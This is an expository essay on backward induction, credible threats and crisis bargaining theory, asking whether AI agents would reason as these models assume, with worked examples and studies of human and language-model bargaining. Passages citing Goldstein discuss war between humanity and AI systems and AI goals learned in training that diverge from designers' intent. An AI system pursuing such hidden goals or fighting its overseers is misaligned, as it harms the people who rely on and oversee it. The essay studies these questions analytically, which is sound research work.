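# Would AI agents reason by backward induction, as crisis bargaining models assume?

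## Backward induction and credible threats

Backward induction is a way of solving a game played in steps. A player works out the best move at the last step, uses that to find the best move at the step before, and so on back to the present. Political scientists use it in crisis bargaining models, in which two sides divide something in dispute and either can fight instead of agreeing. In these models, a threat or promise is credible only if the side that made it would still want to carry it out when the time came.

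Several researchers now apply these models to artificial intelligence. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a bargaining model of war to argue that failures of information and of commitment are especially likely between humanity and AI systems with broadly human capabilities. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, asks when such systems would fight each other, and starts from the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanations for wars between states. Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and there is normally some division that both sides would prefer. One standard answer depends on looking ahead. Suppose country A expects country B to become much stronger. B can promise today not to exploit its strength, but A concludes that B will want more once it is stronger, and attacks now. This explanation works only if A reasons back from B's later behavior,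 so predictions that apply it to AI agents assume that the agents reason this way too.

### Trees, strategies and equilibria

A game tree shows every way a game can be played. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) defines it as a tree with a single root, where each point at which play continues belongs to one player, the branches from that point are that player's available actions, and each end point gives every player a payoff. "Perfect information" means that players see all earlier moves.

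A strategy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every point at which the player could have to move, including points that the plan itself rules out. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, concedes that this is an odd use of the word, since a player who intends to end the game at once must still specify what she would do if it went on. Threats have to be described this way because a threat is a plan for a situation it is supposed to prevent. Game theorists call behaviour in such situations off-path behaviour.

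A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by switching alone. Write s* for the whole set, s*₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i, and uᵢ for i's payoff. Then s* is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(r, s*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy r.

The test evaluates strategies only from the start of the game. A subgame perfect equilibrium, a refinement introduced by the economist Reinhard Selten, must pass the same test in every subgame. A subgame is whatever remains of the game after any sequence of moves, whether or not the players would make those moves.

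Backward induction finds these equilibria. In the version in Bonanno's (2015) game theory textbook, the solver starts at a point whose branches all lead to end points, picks the action that gives the mover the highest payoff, and assigns the resulting payoffs to that point. The solver then treats that point as an end point and repeats the step until the root has payoffs. The procedure doesn't determine which action to choose when two tie, can't start in a game without a last move, and generally can't identify a single best action when players move simultaneously.

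### A threat nobody would carry out

Osborne's entry game has two moves. A challenger decides whether to enter a market (or a political race, or, among animals, a contest for a mate). If the challenger enters, the incumbent either fights or acquiesces. The challenger's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Incumbent's plan: acquiesce | Incumbent's plan: fight |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger enters | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
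| Challenger stays out | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the challenger enters and the incumbent acquiesces. In the other, the challenger stays out because the incumbent plans to fight, and the incumbent loses nothing by this plan because it never has to carry it out. But once the challenger has entered, the incumbent gets a payoff of 0 from fighting and 1 from acquiescing, so the threat is not credible and only the first equilibrium is subgame perfect. Osborne adds that an incumbent able to bind itself in advance to fight would keep the challenger out and get 2 instead of 1.

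Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, applies the same problem to a crisis. One side chooses whether to escalate or hold back, and the other sees that choice before making its own. If both escalate, each gets −5. If only one does, that side gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither does, both get 0. In one Nash equilibrium, the first side holds back because the second plans to escalate whatever the first does. That threat is not credible, because once the first side has escalated, the second would rather lose 1 than 5. Another equilibrium contains an empty promise. The second side plans always to hold back, but if the first side held back, the second would get 1 by escalating and 0 by keeping its promise. Ruling out both leaves one equilibrium, in which the first side escalates and the second holds back. The second side can neither deter nor reassure the first, because the first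 knows what the second will prefer at each point.

Selten invented the chain-store game to examine whether an incumbent can make its threat to fight credible by fighting one challenger to deter later ones. In the two-town version that Bonanno works through, it cannot. The store earns $5 million in a town where nobody enters, $2 million where it shares the market and nothing where it fights. Fighting in the first town would be worthwhile if it deterred the second entrant, because the store would earn a total of $5 million, against $4 million from sharing twice. But in the second town there is no later entrant to deter, so the store will share there whatever happened in the first. The second entrant knows this and enters anyway. Fighting the first entrant would therefore leave the store with a total of only $2 million. The first entrant can work this out too, so it also enters. Bonanno notes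 that for reputation to matter, the model has to include some uncertainty on the players' part.

### A three-stage bargain

The same reasoning can determine exactly how two players divide a sum. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people bargained over 100 points with each other and with the language model GPT-5.4, using a design from a 1989 experiment by Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth. The first player proposes a split. If the second player refuses it, the second player proposes another. If the first player refuses that, the first player makes a final offer, and if the second player refuses it, both get zero. Each extra stage multiplies the first player's payoff by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

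Begin at the third stage. The second player gets nothing by refusing, so the first player can offer nothing and keep all 100.

At the second stage, the first player can therefore expect 100 points one stage later, which are worth 100 × 0.6 = 60 points now. The second player has to offer 60 for the first player to accept, and keeps 40.

At the first stage, the second player can wait for those 40 points, which are worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 at the start. The first player therefore offers 16 and keeps 84, and the game ends.

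The answer is "about" 16 because an offer of exactly 16 leaves the second player indifferent. If indifferent players refuse and offers must be in whole points, the opening offer rises to 17.

Play never reaches stages two and three, but they determine the first player's opening offer. If the game ended after stage two, the second player would make the final offer and could keep all 100 points, worth 40 at the start, so the first player would have to open with 40. Adding a third stage lowers that opening offer to 16. An agent that planned only one stage ahead and treated that stage as the last would offer 40 instead of 16.

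### What the method needs from the players

Almost none of the human participants opened at 16. GPT-5.4 did so once in 260 games and opened at 40 in 253 of them. Neither result alone shows that the players failed to reason backward, because the prediction of 16 depends on three separate things.

To use backward induction, a player has to be able to do the computation. This is easy with three stages, but game trees grow fast. Bonanno describes a game where two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. Drawing just the first four moves takes 10,000 points, but a player can solve the game without drawing it by working back from 100. A player who has to move at 89 cannot win against good play, nor can one at 78, 67 and so on down to 1, so the first player should choose 1. A correct answer is weak evidence that a player reasoned this way.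 Fu and colleagues later asked GPT-5.4 to explain its opening offers, and in one explanation it correctly put the second player's value of refusing at 16 points. It calculated this by supposing that the second player might receive all 100 points in stage three and discounting them twice, although the second player should expect nothing in that stage. The correct calculation takes the 40 points the second player would get in stage two and discounts them once. Both give 16 because the discount factor is also 40 per cent.

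Backward induction also requires a player to want the highest payoff at each point where it has a choice. This can fail in two ways. First, the model may have the wrong payoffs. Bonanno imagines a junior business partner who can accept $30,000 or refuse and end up with $20,000 after a lawsuit. The junior partner refuses, because punishing an unfair offer is worth giving up $10,000. A senior partner who knows this will offer an even split. Backward induction still works here once the payoffs reflect what the junior partner cares about. Second, an agent may stick to a plan even after it would do better to abandon it. This case is harder because the payoffs may already be correct, but the agent is no longer choosing move by move. Backward induction therefore doesn't apply to an incumbent that fights because it decided beforehand to be the kind that fights.

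Finally, each player has to believe that the other side meets both conditions. Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that play reaches the backward-induction outcome if the players' rationality is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). Balkenborg and Winter showed in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that each player needs to know only that the players are rational at later decision points, not at earlier ones.

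Theorists dispute what happens to that belief after a surprise. Suppose the first player opens with an offer of 5, which backward induction rules out. The second player must now plan stage two against an opponent who has just departed from the theory. The economist Ken Binmore holds that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after such a deviation. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply the backward-induction solution. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) reconciles the two theorems by tracing them to different readings of the claim that a player would act rationally at a given point if she were to reach it. The dispute matters for crisis models because deterrence in them depends on moves that nobody expects to see.

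Players can also reach the same equilibrium in a less demanding way. Osborne points out that if players have long experience of a game, and everyone occasionally makes mistakes or experiments, they can learn how others behave in every subgame without considering whether those others are rational. They still need accurate beliefs about what the other side will do.

An agent that gets those beliefs wrong can score much worse, as Srivastava and Aglan (2026) found in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*. They built a rule-based agent for a competition in bargaining and similar games against a mixture of humans, language-model agents and simple programs. The agent computes its backward-induction share, then adjusts its demands to what the other entrants have tended to do. An early version applied the theory correctly and offered away more than half the pot whenever the opponent held the last move,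 but its opponents were not reasoning by backward induction and mostly settled near an even split. When the researchers replayed thousands of logged bargaining games with the equilibrium rules alone, the agent's score fell by about 2,000 points, equivalent to 25 percentile points against other players' results, and roughly a third of the replays ended with no deal. Much of that drop depends on a statistical model of how opponents would have responded, but the loss was still 418 to 678 points in replays where the logs determined every opponent move.

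So an opening offer of 40 from GPT-5.4 could mean that the model looked only one stage ahead, gave weight to fairness, or expected a human to reject 16. Each of these explanations would apply differently in a crisis.

Expectations about AI agents are similarly divided. On one view, capable agents would fit crisis bargaining models better than people do, because they calculate more reliably and have no pride to protect. The language-model agents in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) did cite backward induction in their private logs once they knew which round was the last. Others expect language-model agents to recite the argument but fail to follow it when they make offers, accept them or issue threats. A third view is that ideal agents would stop choosing move by move and adopt whichever policy is best as a whole. The agents in Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of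 AI bargaining* are similar, in that they lock in entire programs backed by fully credible commitments.

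## What crisis bargaining models ask of the two sides

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that, because war is costly, an explanation has to show what kept the two sides from finding or trusting a deal that both preferred. Showing that fighting looked attractive to somebody is not enough. Fearon finds two convincing answers for rational states that act as single agents. Either one side knows something that it has reason to misrepresent, or one side would later want to break the deal.

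### The bargaining range

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins it with probability 0.6, and the war does 10 in damage to A and 15 to B. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. These add up to 75, which is less than 100 because of the 25 in damage. Any split of the prize that gives A more than 50 and less than 75 leaves both sides better off than fighting.

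These splits are the bargaining range. If the prize is worth 1, p is A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are each side's costs of war, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Fearon's proof assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes to gamble over the prize, and that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they want. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that deals better than war exist even without the last two assumptions. If A and B cannot split the prize, they can draw lots and give A a 60 per cent chance of winning. The draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is more than each expects from war. But the loser may then fight anyway, so Powell concludes that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems.

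A bargaining range follows from what the two sides want, whether or not either of them reasons backward. But which split they agree on, and whether they agree at all, depends on how they bargain. In the simplest version, A makes one final demand and B either accepts it or fights. B does better to accept any demand that leaves it more than 25, so A demands 75 and captures everything the two sides save by not fighting. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, give this as the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium.

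The same game has many other Nash equilibria. B might plan to fight unless it gets 45, in which case A does best to demand 55. B might also plan to fight whatever A demands. A then gets 50 regardless, so it may as well demand all 100, and B fights because 25 is better than nothing. Neither side could gain by changing its plan alone, so two fully informed sides can go to war in a Nash equilibrium. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because B's plan includes fighting over a demand of 60, when B would rather take the remaining 40 than fight for 25. In this game, then, the prediction that well-informed sides will settle depends on B accepting an offer worth more to it than fighting, and on A expecting B to do so.

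### When A does not know B's costs

Now suppose that only B knows what war would cost it. The cost is either 5 or 25, with equal probability. War is worth 35 to a low-cost B and 15 to a high-cost B.

A has two demands worth considering, 65 and 85. Both types of B will accept 65, so A can have that for certain. A high-cost B will accept 85, but a low-cost B will fight. Demanding 85 therefore gives A 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 50 = 67.5 on average, so A demands 85 and accepts a 50 per cent chance of war.

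A takes the gamble whenever the probability of a high-cost B is above (5 + 10) / (25 + 10), or about 0.43, according to the formula that Fey and colleagues give for this case. If A had known B's cost, it would have demanded 65 from a low-cost B and 85 from a high-cost B. There would have been no war, and A would have received 75 on average.

A would learn nothing by asking B whether its costs are high or low. A high-cost B would get 35 instead of 15 by passing for a low-cost one, so both types would give the same answer. Fearon proves more generally that when statements don't themselves affect payoffs, and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

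His main historical case is July 1914. On 18 July Germany's secretary of state cabled his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador to Russia that his country would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

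Costly actions can be more informative. A state can mobilise troops, sign an alliance or stake its leaders' standing at home, and an opponent can learn from this if a less determined state would not have done the same. Fearon warns that the actions that best distinguish determined states from others are often those that make war more likely. Costly signals wouldn't help in the example above. If a low-cost B proved its cost of fighting, A would lower its demand to 65 and leave B with 35, which is what B gets by fighting. B therefore has no reason to send a costly signal.

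Fearon solves this game for its perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player makes the best move from that point on, given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. This extends the logic of backward induction to games with hidden information. A has to work out how each possible B would answer each demand and weight those answers by their probability.

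Powell doubts that private information explains as much about war as political scientists have claimed. In the standard models, a fully informed state would always rather concede what its opponent requires than fight. Yet Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted and deciding not to concede it. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way, since the fighters usually learn each other's strength and determination within a few years. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

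### When power is about to shift

In the example of the commitment problem, both sides know everything, including B's cost of 15. The dispute now lasts two periods, with 100 to divide in each. A's chance of winning a war is 0.8 in the first period and 0.2 in the second. A war in the first period settles the division for both periods, and each side bears its costs once. B makes the offers.

Backward induction starts with the second period. Fighting then would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to A, so B offers 10 and keeps 90.

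In the first period, B can offer at most the whole 100. Peace therefore gives A no more than 110 over the two periods. Fighting at once gives A 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, so A attacks. B ends up with 0.2 × 200 − 15 = 25.

Both sides can see that they would do better if B handed over 100 now and 55 later, which would give A 155 and leave B with 45. B would gladly promise this, but A knows that B would have no reason to hand over more than 10 once the second period came. War therefore happens even though neither side has misjudged anything.

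Fearon's own model has the same structure with an unlimited number of periods, and he finds preventive war in its unique subgame perfect equilibrium when the shift in power is large enough. He points out that the declining side doesn't need to fear a later attack. In the example, nobody would attack A in the second period, and A fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept then.

The rising side can sometimes prevent the war by limiting its own rise. If B could keep A's chance of winning at 0.6 in the second period, it would have to offer A 50 in that period. Together with 100 in the first period, this matches the 150 that A could get by fighting. B would keep 50, twice what it would have after a war. Fearon sees this kind of restraint in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. But he thinks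 that German leaders' fear of growing Russian power in 1914 made them more willing to risk war and did not cause the war by itself.

An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. In a single period where A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, attacking first is worth 65 to A and 40 to B. A settlement that tempted neither side to attack would have to give them at least 105 in total, but they have only 100 to divide. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often large enough to rule out every stable settlement, since European states had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914.

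States can also bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as high ground on a border. Powell recounts a later result of Fearon's that the two sides never fight in the unique subgame perfect equilibrium, as long as small concessions shift power only slightly. The stronger side makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the weaker side exactly indifferent between fighting and giving way. The weaker side therefore gains nothing by fighting at once, even though each concession leads to another demand. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts power sharply.

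### Which results need backward induction

In the two-period example, A foresaw that B would use its new strength and worked out exactly how little B would offer. Powell's argument requires only the first step. B could get 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65 by fighting in the second period, so it will not settle for less in any equilibrium. A can therefore hope for at most 35 in the second period and 135 in all. That is more than the 110 that backward induction gives, but less than the 150 A would get by fighting in the first period. A therefore fights even if it has no idea where between 10 and 35 B's later offer would fall.

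Powell turns this into a general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can guarantee itself rises by more than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, the amount B can guarantee itself rises from 25 to 65, a gain of 40. The surplus is 200 − 150 − 25 = 25. Since 40 is more than 25, no equilibrium is peaceful, whether or not it is subgame perfect.

For smaller shifts, the outcome depends on backward induction. Suppose A's initial chance of winning is 0.7, so that fighting at once is worth 130. Backward induction still predicts war, because A would get only 110 from peace. But if A could commit to fighting in the second period unless it received 32, B would agree, since it would keep 68, compared with 65 from fighting. A would then get 132 from peace. An agent that chooses move by move cannot make this threat credible, because in the second period it would accept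 11 rather than fight for 10, but an agent that chooses whole policies might be able to.

Fearon makes a related claim about his own model, that the declining side would not need to fight now if it could commit to fighting later. This is right when A's initial chance is 0.7 but too strong when it is 0.8, because B would never concede more than 35 and no threat could raise A's total above 135.

Even Powell's result requires A to look ahead. If A considered only the first period, it would value a war at 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 and accept an offer of 70. It would then receive 10 in the second period. A's failure to look ahead would prevent the war, but A would get a total of 80 instead of the 150 it could have had.

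The results about private information divide in a similar way. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), wanted conclusions that don't depend on who makes offers, in what order or how often. They use Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's given what the player privately knows. This equilibrium doesn't require threats off the path of play to be credible. They firmly require only that agreements be voluntary, so that either side can always choose war over a settlement it likes less.

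Researchers use a theorem called the revelation principle to cover every possible game at once. Under this theorem, any equilibrium outcome of a complicated game could also result from a simple procedure in which each side reports what it knows and has no reason to lie. So if no such procedure can guarantee peace, no form of negotiation can.

When the sides are uncertain only about each other's costs, some forms of negotiation guarantee peace. In the example with the unknown cost, a mediator could propose 60 for A and 40 for B. A prefers 60 to the 50 it expects from war, and B prefers 40 to war whether its cost is 5 or 25. The 50 per cent risk of war arose because A could make a final demand and chose to gamble. A peaceful procedure of this kind cannot give B a larger share for having a low cost, because a high-cost B would then pretend to have a low one.

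Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose each side's army is strong or weak with equal probability, and each side knows only its own strength. A strong army beats a weak one with probability 0.9, and equally matched armies each win with probability 0.5, so a side with a strong army expects to win with probability 0.7. With costs of 10 and 15 as before, war is worth 60 to a strong A and 55 to a strong B. A procedure that always kept the peace would have to give each side the same amount on average whether it was strong or weak, since otherwise weak sides would claim to be strong. Each side would therefore have to get at least what war is worth to it when strong, which takes 115 in total, and there is only 100 to divide. If war cost each side 10 more, 95 would be enough and peace would be possible. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that when the costs of war are low, every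 negotiation with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war. Agents that ignore threats that aren't credible are no safer from this risk than agents that believe them.

Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, show that a single final demand is a less crude picture of diplomacy than it looks. They study crises in which one side has private information and bargaining doesn't change what a war would be worth. If the players don't randomise and the game contains no chance events after the start, every equilibrium has the same terms and the same risk of war as some take-it-or-leave-it offer.

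Their reason is again that B is tempted to pretend. If two versions of B both settle, they must get the same terms, because otherwise the one with the worse terms would copy the other. Any B that would rather fight than take those terms fights. The outcome is the same as after an ultimatum. The argument requires only that no version of B can gain by imitating another, which is true in every Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't depend on backward induction.

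Backward induction does play a part when Fey and Kenkel allow many rounds. Suppose A demands 85 and B refuses but keeps talking. A might conclude that B has a low cost of fighting, and A would rather settle for 65 than fight for 50. But if B expected A to soften, a high-cost B would also refuse and wait for the better offer. A would then learn nothing from a refusal and have no reason to soften. Fey and Kenkel find that A makes the same demand as in the one-round game, and that any B that will fight does so at once because delay is costly. To reach this result, they have to work out what each side would do after every possible history, including refusals that never happen in equilibrium. If A softened without this reasoning, its opponents would learn to refuse.

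Their evidence from real crises is suggestive at best. Among 406 crises between 1918 and 2007, war followed in 13 per cent of those with an ultimatum and 14 per cent of those without. This small difference fits their prediction that states will choose among equally good ways of bargaining, but it is also consistent with many other theories, and the data cannot rule out a real effect of ultimatums.

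Backward induction can also fail to give a single answer. Slantchev showed in 2003 that fully informed states may fight in a subgame perfect equilibrium, even when peaceful equilibria also exist. Each side goes on fighting because it expects a worse settlement if it gives in early. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, classify this as a coordination problem. Powell considers it a weak explanation of war unless someone can say why the players would end up in the bad equilibrium when a better one is available. That is a fair criticism of a theory of war, but a particular pair of agents could still fight if each expected the other to, even if both reasoned perfectly.

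| Result | Equilibrium concept | Does it need backward induction? |
|---|---|---|
| Some bargains are better than war | None | No |
| A demands 75 and B accepts | Subgame perfect | Yes |
| A risks war because it doesn't know B's cost | Perfect Bayesian | Yes, for each possible B |
| A moderate shift in power causes war | Subgame perfect | Yes |
| A large shift in power causes war | Any equilibrium | No, but A must expect B to use its strength |
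| Uncertainty about strength makes some risk of war unavoidable when costs are low | Bayesian-Nash | No |
| One-round bargaining is equivalent to an ultimatum | Bayesian-Nash | No |
| Bargaining over many rounds is equivalent to an ultimatum | Perfect Bayesian | Yes |
| Fully informed sides fight although they could have peace | Subgame perfect | It allows both outcomes |

### Threats that leave something to chance

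Nuclear weapons make the credibility of threats an urgent problem. Suppose B holds a prize worth 100 that A wants, and each side would lose 1,000 in an all-out war. A threatens to start the war unless B gives up the prize. The threat is not credible, because A would lose more in the war than the prize is worth, so B keeps the prize.

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way around this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A country that would never choose to start a nuclear war can still deliberately raise the risk of one. It can put forces on alert, or send ships into waters where a collision or a nervous officer might set off a war that neither government wanted. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

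Suppose A can take a step that carries a 4 per cent risk of all-out war, and B will give up the prize if war doesn't happen. The step is worth 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 56 to A, and doing nothing is worth 0. A would therefore take the step, so the threat to take it is credible, unlike the threat of certain war.

Whether B yields depends on how much more risk it expects to face. B would rather run a single 4 per cent risk of war than lose the prize, but it does better to yield if holding out would mean a total risk above about 9 per cent, because the expected loss from war then exceeds the value of keeping the prize. Each side has to judge how many more steps the other will take, so the contest favours the side that seems willing to bear more risk.

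The danger also has to be partly outside both sides' control. If A could always call off the war at the last moment, B would expect it to do so, and the threat would again be empty. War must therefore be able to start by chance, since no rational government would choose to start it. This is why Fey and Kenkel's equivalence with ultimatums doesn't extend to brinkmanship. When a move sets off a lottery between war and further talks, B may face a probability of war between zero and one, which a plain ultimatum cannot reproduce.

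## The view that capable AI agents would fit the models better than people do

Crisis bargaining models describe players who calculate without error, care only about their payoffs and expect the same of their opponents. Few people are like this. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI research as an attempt to build such a player, a synthetic *homo economicus*. They suggest that if the attempt nearly succeeds, some economic theories may describe machines better than people. Their suggestion is tentative and concerns rationality in general, so it covers backward induction only if a rational machine would also reason that way in a crisis.

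Goldstein relies on backward induction more directly but doesn't argue that AI systems would be better at it than people. He counts the ability to use game theory as part of what makes an AI system strategic, and he assumes that both sides will mostly act rationally. He calls this a worst case because it means that war can break out even when both sides play their best strategies. He also uses backward induction, without naming it, to argue that humanity might attack before AI systems grow stronger. That argument mostly requires people to look ahead. AI systems need to do so only if they are to foresee the attack and strike first. Goldstein also doubts that the bargaining model fits people who are sure that AI systems will always be docile, since they may put their own chance of victory at 1 and see nothing to bargain over.

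These claims imply that capable agents would fit crisis models better than people do only if three premises also hold. The first is that people depart from backward induction mainly because they don't look far enough ahead, and that machines can. The second is that AI agents would pursue the same payoff at every point in the game. The third is that each side would be confident that the other reasons this way too.

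### How far ahead people look

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, had pairs of people bargain over $5 in three rounds, with the sum halving after each refusal. The player who opened also made the final offer. In the last round she could keep all of the remaining $1.25, so in the middle round her opponent would have to offer her $1.25 of the $2.50 and keep the rest. By backward induction, she should therefore open by offering $1.25, but the average opening offer was $2.11.

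Generosity might explain this, since an equal split is $2.50. But a player who looked one round ahead and treated it as the last would also offer $2.50, because her opponent could then claim all the money that remained. To separate the two explanations, the researchers recorded which amounts the players looked at on a computer display, in what order and for how long. Unless they had been taught backward induction, the players didn't look at the later rounds in the way it requires.

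The researchers also told some players that they were bargaining with "robots" that would play the subgame perfect equilibrium. Players had no need to be fair to a robot, but in the 1998 working paper by Johnson and colleagues, their average offer fell only to $1.84. After a lesson in backward induction, offers to the robots fell to $1.22. Playing against a robot therefore closed 27 cents of the 86-cent gap between the usual offer and the equilibrium, and teaching closed the rest. The researchers attribute most of the gap to limited computation and some of it to fairness. The 27 cents may overstate the effect of fairness, because a player facing such a robot also has no reason to fear that it will miscalculate and reject the offer.

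Fu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Heggedal and McKay (2024), who varied the number of rounds in this kind of bargaining and found no effect on how people played. Under backward induction, the number of rounds should matter a great deal, as in the three-stage bargain over 100 points.

People may not think hard when only a few dollars are at stake. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2026), in *High-stakes failures of backward induction*, studied a game with larger prizes, from the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Three contestants take turns spinning a wheel marked in multiples of 5 up to 100. Each can stop after one spin or spin again and add the two scores. Whoever gets closest to 100 without going over reaches a final, with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars.

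The first contestant should stop only if her first spin is 70 or more, because her score has to survive two opponents. If she forgot about the last contestant, she would stop at 60 or more. That is the correct rule for a second contestant who is already ahead, since she has only one opponent left.

In 10,071 games between 1979 and 2021, first contestants chose correctly 93.4 per cent of the time, but most of the choices were easy. When the first spin landed close to the threshold, they were right 72.9 per cent of the time. Their mistakes were concentrated at 60 and 65, where they stopped too soon. In recent seasons, stopping at 60 cost a contestant about $1,189 in expected winnings.

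Second contestants' mistakes were much more evenly divided between stopping too soon and spinning too often. Looking one step ahead is enough for them, because their next opponent is also the last. Another possible reason for stopping early is that contestants would hate to knock themselves out by going over 100, but that should affect second contestants too.

In the best-fitting model, about 41 per cent of contestants look only one step ahead, and all contestants make random errors. The model's estimates imply that a contestant who looks all the way ahead picks the better option only about 83 per cent of the time when it is worth $1,000 more. The share looking only one step ahead fell from 65 per cent in the first of four periods to 18 per cent in the last, which suggests that people learned from decades of the show.

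These results support the premise about lookahead. The contestants' mistakes had little to do with fairness, and a computer can calculate the correct threshold. But a language model playing the game may not do that calculation, even if it could write a program that does.

### Fairness and refusals

Limited lookahead can't explain how people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The proposer has to think only one move ahead and, if both players care only about money, should offer almost nothing. In experiments, proposers usually offer much more, and responders often turn down small offers. Kamiński (2017), in *Backward Induction*, therefore calls the method's predictive power in this game questionable. The simplest crisis game is also an ultimatum, and people in B's position might fight rather than accept a demand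 that left them with only slightly more than war would.

Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, found that the equilibrium for bargainers who care only about money predicted little of what players did. The first mover had an advantage, but not the one the equilibrium predicted. Some players also refused an offer and then proposed a division that was worth less to them. For example, with a discount factor of 0.4, a player might refuse 30 points and then ask for 60 in the next stage, which are worth only 24 at the start. Ochs and Roth concluded that the players wanted something besides money.

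Limited lookahead and a dislike of unequal splits both seem to be needed to explain people's behavior, with limited lookahead having more effect on what they offer and fairness on what they refuse. If people reasoned backward perfectly and only disliked unequal splits, they would have offered the robots $1.25, as Johnson and colleagues point out.

Some researchers avoid the problem by using games that one player must win and the other lose. In *A Pure Test of Backward Induction*, Hall had people play "Race to 21", a shorter game similar to the race to 100. Players reasoned backward more often when they could also earn money for making the correct move near the middle of the game. People can evidently learn backward induction when they have a nearer target.

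A player who refuses unfair offers may be using backward induction perfectly, like Bonanno's junior partner, whereas a player who looks only one step ahead isn't using it. An AI agent would fit the models better than the player who refuses unfair offers only if the agent's payoffs were easier to write down than a person's.

### Whether the payoffs are fixed and known

Some AI agents' goals would be known to others. A company can tell a program to negotiate the lowest price it can, for example. But Goldstein points out that AI systems learn their goals in training rather than simply being given them by designers. The reward used in training may differ from what the designers wanted, and a goal that looked right in training may lead to unexpected behaviour elsewhere. An agent could therefore pursue one fixed payoff at every move without anybody else knowing what it was.

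A's misjudgment of how much an AI system cares about the damage from war can cause a war even if both sides reason backward correctly, just as A's ignorance of B's costs could. An AI system that cared less about the damage than A supposed would refuse a demand that A expected it to accept.

A developer might also retrain an agent, or an operator might change its instructions, during a long dispute. The agent that has to keep a promise would then have different aims from the one that made it. An opponent would have to predict what the people in charge will want later, which is about as hard as predicting people in any other crisis.

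Even if an agent's payoffs are fixed and public, it may follow the policy with the highest overall payoff instead of maximising its payoff at each move.

### The centipede game and Aumann's theorem

Even an agent that looks ahead perfectly and has simple, public payoffs has to predict its opponent, and the centipede game shows how much can depend on that prediction. Two players, A and B, take turns with two piles of coins, one of 4 and one of 1. On each turn, a player can either take the larger pile and leave the other player the smaller one, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles both piles. After four passes, the game ends and A gets the larger pile.

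| How the game ends | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A takes at move 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B takes at move 2 | 2 | 8 |
| A takes at move 3 | 16 | 4 |
| B takes at move 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Both always pass | 64 | 16 |

At move 4, B prefers 32 to 16 and takes. At move 3, A therefore prefers 16 to 8 and takes. At move 2, B prefers 8 to 4, and at move 1, A prefers 4 to 2. So A takes 4 coins on the first move and leaves B with 1, though each would have had at least 16 if both had passed every time.

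The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981 to show how counterintuitive backward induction can be. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, describe many experiments since 1992 in which people depart from the equilibrium, in games with different lengths, payoffs and numbers of players. In their own experiment, people let the game run longer when they had to choose a stopping point in advance than when they decided move by move, although standard theory predicts no difference. Their best explanation combines random errors with a model in which each player thinks everyone else is less sophisticated.

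A gets 4 by taking at move 1. If A passes, it gets 2 when B takes and can get 16 when B passes. Passing is therefore better as long as A thinks the chance that B will pass is above one in seven.

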